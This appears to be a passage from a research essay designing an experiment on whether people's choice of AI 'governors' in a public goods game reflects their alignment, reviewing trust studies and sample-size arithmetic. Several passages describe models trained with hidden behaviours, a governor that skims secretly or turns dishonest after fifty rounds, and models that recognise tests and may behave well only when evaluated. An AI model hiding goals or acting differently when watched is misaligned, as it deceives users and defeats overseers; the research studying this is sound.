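The finding fits current AI less well. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded to AI about a fifth of a standard deviation more negatively, but the difference was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Responses were more negative than average in public safety, which may be closer to governing than most consumer products.

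A second large review, of more than 160 studies, found that whether people prefer AI depends on the task. According to MIT Sloan, they prefer it when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If that carries over to governors, people might welcome an AI that divides a fund by a formula but object to the same AI deciding whether a member had a good excuse for not paying.

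People also seem to expect worse from machine rule than they get. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* describes a field experiment with 504 online workers. In earlier studies, people who imagined having an algorithmic manager predicted they would find it unfair and feel less committed. The workers in the experiment, who actually had one, did neither. They also didn't work harder or feel more motivated, unlike employees who had reported these effects at companies with such managers. A vote held before anyone had tried an AI governor could reflect the pessimism of people who were only imagining one.

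Recent experiments suggest that people's reliance on an AI tool falls gradually as they see more errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. From one error to five, the tool's success rate fell by 44% but bids fell by only 22%, so people weren't abandoning it. The study found no reliable evidence that errors on easy diagrams put people off more than errors on hard ones.

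Excessive trust may now be the more common problem. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants followed a language model's advice 83% of the time on their first trial. When they were unsure of their own answer, even a consistently unhelpful model persuaded them 61% of the time. Reliance fell to about chance only among people who were already confident and also received feedback showing the model was wrong.

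That finding limits Denrell's asymmetry. People correct overestimates only if they can see the results that contradict them. A governor that skims from the fund and also writes the accounts can maintain a good first impression indefinitely, so among AI governors, overestimates as well as underestimates may last.

Some people are still averse to AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The rejection rate for correct advice was about 45% in each group. But people may reject good advice simply because they trust their own answer, without disliking machines.

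Differences between people can look like punishment of an AI for an obvious mistake. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants changed their minds in 10.7% of cases right after an AI had contradicted something they firmly believed, and in 22.0% of other cases. Once the researchers accounted for who the participants were and what the AI was recommending, the difference shrank to 0.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Much of the original gap apparently arose because some participants were more stubborn than others and the tasks differed.

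Prior attitudes may matter most by affecting how many chances people give an AI. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) studied software developers, including both frequent and infrequent users of AI tools. When the tools failed in similar ways, frequent users experimented and looked for advice, while many infrequent users gave up quickly. Those who had expected little tended to treat the failure as proof that they had been right. One developer had typed short phrases, as if into a search engine, before learning that the tool needed "a short story", while a teammate with much the same problem gave up on it.

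Wary people may cause the failures they expect. *The guarded engagement loop* argues that cautious users put less into their exchanges with a language model, get poorer answers, and conclude that the model is unreliable. The same could happen in a public goods game. Suppose a governor fines members 0.7 tokens for every token they hold back, and four new members doubt that the fine will make the others contribute. If all four contribute nothing, each ends the round with 6 tokens. Each would have had 32 if they had all contributed in full, and 20 if nobody had contributed and there had been no governor.

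### Strict rules and generous openings

Bad luck affects the governors fairly evenly, so it mostly cancels out when enough people are choosing. But the rules can also cause a bad start, and then people all make the same mistake.

A lenient governor only shares the pool equally, while a strict one also imposes the fine of 0.7. Members of both funds start by contributing 12 of their 20 tokens. Each member's contribution then falls by 2 tokens a round under the lenient governor until it reaches 0, and rises by 2 tokens a round under the strict one until it reaches 20.

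| Round | A member earns under the lenient governor | A member earns under the strict governor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 32.0 |

After three rounds, members have earned a total of 78.0 tokens under the lenient governor and 72.6 under the strict one. Total earnings under the strict governor move ahead in the fourth round, by less than half a token, and after ten rounds they are 294 to the lenient governor's 225. If a thousand people tried each governor for three rounds and compared the totals, they would all choose the lenient one, which earns them less over ten rounds. The change comes quickly with these invented numbers. Among the Erfurt students who played without the history, the punishment institution's earnings took about fifteen rounds on average to overtake the other institution's.

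People are also slow to notice when something bad gets better. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, had 525 people choose 100 times between a safe 250 points and a gamble that paid either 500 points or nothing. The chance of winning the gamble rose steadily from 1% to 100% for some participants and fell from 100% to 1% for others. The two gambles were worth the same overall, and each was the better choice for about half of the experiment.

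Participants took the falling gamble 55% of the time and the rising one 35%. They quickly moved away from the falling gamble as it got worse, but stayed with the safe option long after the rising gamble had become better. The same thing happened when they were shown what the other option would have paid after every choice. Seeing both funds' results, as in Erfurt, may therefore help a strict governor less than one would hope, although the Erfurt players did eventually move.

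A skimming governor can attract members by being generous early. Suppose it gives each new member 5 extra tokens in each of the first three rounds, then takes its usual 3.2 per round. It recovers the 15 tokens within five rounds and profits from then on. Companies often make such offers to new customers, and an honest governor can make them too. But a governor that plans to take more later can recoup a larger bonus, so a choice based on the first few rounds may favour it.

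### Whether longer experience corrects the mistake

According to Denrell, the bias from a first impression disappears as people see more results. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds when people choose for themselves which results to see.

In one study, participants drew balls from two bags without knowing that both contained the same mixture of two colours. The computer made the first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to associate the more familiar bag with the more common colour. They then chose which bag to draw from 84 times, with money at stake. In the first experiment, 300 people could win points, and by the end their beliefs about the two bags no longer differed reliably. In the second, 301 people could only lose points. The false belief also faded when losses were common, but when losses were rare,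 people still thought at the end that the common, harmless colour was 7 percentage points more likely to come from the familiar bag, only slightly down from 9 at the start.

The lasting error was small, and two bags of coloured balls are very different from a governor. But the same pattern is plausible in a fund that seldom does its members obvious harm. Members would stay, see nothing bad happen, and credit the governor, although the other fund would have been just as safe.

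Some people keep using an AI system even after it fails. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students who had received unintended or inconsistent answers were much less likely to stop using ChatGPT, and one student persisted through 141 turns of errors. Heavy users are likely to encounter more errors, which may explain much of the link. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reported interviews in which people who felt that AI let them do more kept using it after serious failures. One participant, an American medical student, explained, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Another participant's chatbot had repeatedly said that a task was almost done, then failed ten hours before a meeting.

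These users had plenty of exposure because they stayed. The reply doesn't work for people who have left a governor, can't see how it is doing now, and have no other reason to go back. It also fails when people choose only once, or when the governor closes before they might have returned. If a governor improves after people leave, even an accurate first impression becomes wrong.

Other people can supply some of the missing experience. The simulation study *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* cites earlier proposals that learning from others' choices could correct the hot stove effect. In the worked example, 54% of those who tried the better governor still had it after nine rounds, and someone who had left might follow them back. That person would be right to return, but a copied choice adds little to the evidence.

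A minimum stay would be more direct. If everyone who tried the better governor had to stay for nine rounds before deciding, wrong departures would fall from 46% to 7%. But the same rule would also keep people under a bad governor for nine rounds, including the 69% who would have left after the first. That governor would have less reason to treat them well in the meantime.

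## An experiment that could separate the explanations

A governor may be popular because its rules are good, or because of sorting, lock-in or first impressions. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to offer people governors already known to be good or bad, and control what each person has seen of them before choosing. A first attempt would need about an hour of each participant's time.

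### Governors with known faults

The experiment uses the public goods game with 20 tokens a round and five governors. All five fine members 1 token for every token they hold back, so members should contribute everything under any of them. (A fine of 0.7 would stop working in groups of six or more, where contributing a token costs a member more than 0.7.) The governors differ only in what they do with the money.

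| Governor | What it does | A member earns, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Returns the whole pool in equal shares | 32 |
| Honest twin | The same, under a different letter | 32 |
| Skimming | Keeps 10% of the pool without saying so | 28.8 |
| Persuasive | Keeps the same 10%, and writes messages trained to win members | 28.8 |
| Raiding | Returns the whole pool, and takes 2 tokens per member from outsiders | 34 |

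The experimenter could train the persuasive governor much as El and Zou trained their models, by rewarding it only for the messages an audience prefers. The other four governors send a plain summary of each round. Because the persuasive governor takes exactly what the skimming one takes, any difference in their popularity must come from the messages.

The multiplier varies at random between 1.2 and 2.0 because, if it were always 1.6, anyone could catch the skimming governor by noticing that a pool of 80 tokens had returned 115.2 instead of 128. Members see only what everyone paid in and got back. Someone who compares one round under each governor will see the honest one pay more about 69% of the time. After ten rounds under each, the honest governor's average return will be higher about 95% of the time, so members can discover the cut, but only if they keep track of returns.

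Many economics laboratories forbid lying to participants. The experimenter can follow that rule by telling participants at the start that some governors may keep money or harm outsiders without disclosing it. This warning will make participants more suspicious than ordinary customers, so the experiment will probably overstate how many people would leave a governor that skims money in real life.

Researchers have already tested a method on AI systems with known faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Because they knew which behaviour each model had, they could measure how often an AI investigator identified it. With ordinary conversation and ten guesses, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts, and with the best additional tool, in 58.0%.

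Planted faults don't always work, however. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models, and only 7 met the preregistered criteria, which included showing the behaviour in more than half of the answers to prompts meant to trigger it. The experimenter should therefore program the 10% cut directly instead of asking a language model to take it, and check every governor on recorded rounds before recruiting anyone. If members can question the governors, the answers need checking too, because Sheshadri and colleagues' models readily confessed until further training stopped them.

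### From random assignment to free movement

Each session has twelve people in three groups of four. The computer first assigns each group a governor at random for ten rounds. Nobody has yet chosen a governor or played under a different one, so differences in earnings between governors in these rounds measure the rule effect.

Each group then spends ten rounds under each of the other four governors. The order varies across groups, and ten orders are enough for every governor to appear equally often in each position and to come right after each of the others equally often. After fifty rounds, everyone has the same amount of experience with all five governors, and nobody has been able to abandon one after a single bad round.

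All twelve participants then privately choose between the same two governors, the honest one and one of the other four. The experimenter shuffles the participants into new groups of four, and in each group one randomly selected member's choice decides who governs for the next five rounds. Since their choices don't affect who is in their group, participants can't be choosing a governor to get particular companions.

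In the next stage, six people start under each of the two governors, and all twelve may switch governors before each of twenty rounds. Choosing a governor now also means choosing companions. If the honest governor barely wins the private picks but ends this stage with nearly everyone, much of its later success came from people following one another.

The last five rounds come after a full disclosure, described below. Participants in Koster and colleagues' experiments finished 34 rounds in 20 to 30 minutes, so 80 rounds should take roughly 50 to 70 minutes.

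Separate sessions change one feature of this design at a time.

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| People may move from the first round, with no rotation | How many give up on a good governor too early |
| Each move costs 30 tokens, and a random half of the members are offered 30 tokens to move | Whether the cost of moving keeps people under a bad governor |
| People see who made each governor instead of a letter | Whether prior attitudes affect the choice |
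| People see every governor's full record before they pick | Whether a bad governor's popularity depends on ignorance |

Testing whether these changes interact, for example whether labels matter more when moving is expensive, would probably need a much larger sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites the statistician Andrew Gelman's warning that estimating such an interaction takes 16 times as many people as estimating a main effect.

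Testing the effect of first impressions doesn't require a separate version of the experiment. Because the multiplier is random, the experimenter can compare people who had an unlucky first round under the honest governor with people who had a lucky one, and see whether their picks still differ many rounds later.

### Paying people to switch

Payments can show more than whether moving is too expensive. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 2,354 participants that used payments to study why so many people search with Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. When the payment ended and they had to choose again, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing.

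That is about 19% of everyone who received the offer, compared with 1.2% of those who were only asked to choose. Many people had apparently stayed with Google because they had never given Bing a proper try, rather than because switching was a nuisance. In the governor experiment, everyone has tried both governors by the time they can move, so a payment for moving tests only whether the move itself deters people. In the sessions without rotation, paying people to spend five rounds under the other governor would also test whether inexperience kept them from moving.

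A third group in the search study accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and nobody asked them to choose again afterwards. Two months later 46% of them were still using Bing, but 42% of those said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. The governor experiment should make everyone confirm their choice each round, so that people who stay for these reasons don't look like satisfied members.

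Allcott and colleagues also made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid to switch, by reversing the order of its search results. These users noticed that the results were worse, yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could have been chance, but the data also can't rule out a drop of about 9 points. People may similarly notice that a governor is skimming and stay anyway, so the experimenter should record members' ratings of each governor as well as whether they leave.

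### Measuring quality without counting members

Testing whether popularity tracks alignment requires measures of alignment that don't depend on the choices being tested. Average earnings in the first ten rounds are the simplest, but they don't show how a governor treats individuals. Suppose a skimming governor took its entire 12.8-token cut from one member of a group of four. Average earnings would still be 28.8, but three members would get 32 and have no reason to complain, while the fourth would get 19.2. The worst-off member's earnings would show this unequal treatment.

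The raiding governor requires a third measure, the losses of outsiders. Its members gain 2 tokens each and outsiders lose 2 tokens for each member, so total earnings per member are still 32, the same as under the honest governor. The outsiders should be real people who have real money at stake but no vote, and the experimenter should report their losses separately.

The fourth measure is what people choose after full disclosure. Before the last five rounds, everyone sees the complete accounts, including the cuts, the outsiders' losses and how the persuasive governor learned to write its messages. They then choose again. This second choice comes closest to showing how people would judge a governor if they were well informed. It can't replace the measure of harm to outsiders, because some people may knowingly pick the raiding governor for the extra 2 tokens.

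### From choices to a likelihood ratio

Two identical governors should attract equal numbers of people on average, which is the reason for including the honest twin. An aligned governor facing an equally good rival therefore has a 50% chance of being any one person's choice, and the likelihood ratio for that choice is

50% ÷ (share of people who choose the misaligned governor over the honest one)

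The shares below are invented, and the last column starts from a 50% prior that a governor is aligned.

| Misaligned governor | Share choosing it over the honest one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of alignment after one person chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming | 25% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Persuasive | 60% | 0.83 | 45% |
| Raiding | 80% | 0.63 | 38% |

With these figures, people's choice of a governor is good evidence that it isn't skimming, but also evidence that it harms outsiders. Whether popularity is evidence of alignment overall would depend on which faults are common. If the three kinds were equally common, people would choose a misaligned governor 55% of the time, and the ratio would be 0.91. If 80% of misaligned governors were plain skimmers and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, the ratio would be 1.47.

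The same calculation works for whole sessions. If a skimming governor won a majority in only one decided session out of ten, a majority would have a likelihood ratio of 5. All of these ratios assume an honest rival, and they would be close to 1 against a collapsed fund.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 55% of people prefer the honest governor to a planted one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs

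n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 784 independent choices

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally popular options.

People in the same group don't choose independently, because they have shared free riders and lucky multipliers. If the correlation between members' choices is ρ and each group has m members, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

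| Choice | Correlation | Factor | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 0 | 1 | 784 |
| Private picks by people who shared a group of four | 0.2 | 1.6 | about 1,250 |
| Final membership after twelve people have moved freely | 0.5 | 6.5 | about 5,100 |

These correlations are guesses. The sessions with the honest twin would give better estimates, since people who agree about two identical governors must be responding to shared luck or to each other. Recording twenty rounds of moves also doesn't make the sample twenty times larger, because the same people are choosing each time.

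Koster and colleagues accounted for correlated votes by comparing their result with 10,000 artificial ones, in which they flipped votes at random but preserved the agreement within each group. They warn that an ordinary test, which treats every vote as independent, may exaggerate the evidence. If votes within each group had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,744 votes in their closest contest would provide about as much evidence as 1,090 independent ones.

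The experiment would cost the most if the bad governor were nearly as popular as an honest one, which is also the most worrying case. If only 25% of people ended up with the skimming governor, 17 sessions of twelve people would be enough to detect it, even at the higher correlation. If 45% ended up with the persuasive one, it would take 425 sessions. Koster and colleagues paid participants up to £8. At £16 each for a game about twice as long, the 425 sessions would cost about £82,000.

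Comparing two versions of the experiment requires even more choices. The experimenter needs about 1,560 independent choices in each version to tell whether labels raise support for a governor from 50% to 55%.

### Language models in place of people

Running the experiment with language models would cost much less than running it with 5,100 people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* ran the 2006 migration experiment with groups of seven AI agents for fifteen rounds, usually with five runs per model.

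| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 2006 | 18.3 | 92.9% (last round) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama is a weaker substitute for the students than its preference for the sanctioning institution suggests, because it reached that preference differently. Its percentage is an average over all rounds, so its agents chose the sanction-free institution in only about 2 of 525 decisions. Most of the students started in the sanction-free institution and switched later. Llama also maintained cooperation with rewards, while the students relied mainly on punishment. The models built for step-by-step reasoning varied widely, and 69% of o1-mini's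 contributions were 5 tokens or less.

Those runs date from early 2025, and newer models haven't settled the matter, because they vary so much that an experimenter could get almost any result by choosing the right one. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in comparable one-off games. Google's models became much more cooperative from one generation to the next, while OpenAI's small models became much less so. A single model can also change during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that one model's contributions without punishment fell from 81% of its tokens to 31% within fifty training steps, although with punishment they stayed between 94% and 97%.

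People also change their behaviour during a game in ways that models may not. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public goods game with 360 combinations of model size and settings. Human contributions had fallen by 0.91 tokens a round in the same game, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. The chance to punish made little difference to how much the models contributed. Teo used the older Qwen 2.5 family, so larger models might do better.

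Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had AI agents elect a manager who could reward and punish them. Groups whose members all ran on the same model held 27 elections and never replaced the manager. Voters like these would make any governor look popular, whatever it did. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about five times as much with generous partners as with extortionate ones, but that their partners' emotions had no detectable effect. Such models might be good at spotting a stingy governor, but their votes couldn't show how many people a governor would win over by being warm.

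Running more simulations won't correct the bias of a model that stands in for human participants. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a rule that a model is unsuitable if its bias is at least as large as the effect being studied. If the true preference were 5 points and the model were off by 3 points in the wrong direction, only 2 points would be left to detect, and the required sample would be (5 ÷ 2)², or about six, times as large. If the model were off by 5 points in that direction, no sample would be large enough to detect the preference. Measuring the bias takes human data, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues in its title against trusting simulated answers just because they look realistic.

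Language models would still be useful in rehearsals, where they could expose badly written instructions, find loopholes in the fines and serve as the first audience for the persuasive governor. But the shares in the likelihood ratio should come from people.

### Time, stakes and governors that recognise a test

The experiment would last about an hour, even with 5,100 people. The experimenter could program a governor to behave honestly for fifty rounds and start skimming in the fifty-first, but couldn't observe how several years under one governor would affect its members' habits and values.

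The stakes would also be tiny. At the 2006 exchange rate of one euro per 100 tokens, staying with the skimming governor for all twenty rounds of free movement would cost a member 64 cents. People whose income depended on a governor would have more reason to check its accounts, but might also be more afraid to move. Paying more per token would give members more reason to check, but would do little to reproduce that fear.

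A more capable governor could also recognise that it was in an experiment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. A token game with numbered rounds would be easy to recognise as an experiment.

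Whether models act on this knowledge is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. But suspicion didn't consistently change the models' behaviour, and in one case a model decided it was probably in a test and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised that it was being evaluated.

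The planted governors avoid this problem because their faults are programmed, but a governor submitted by a company might behave well only during tests. Participants would then be right to choose it based on what they saw, and it would score well on all four measures of quality. The experimenter could instead let people choose between governors within a service they already use, where nothing marks the choice as a test. But then nobody would know in advance which governor was the honest one.
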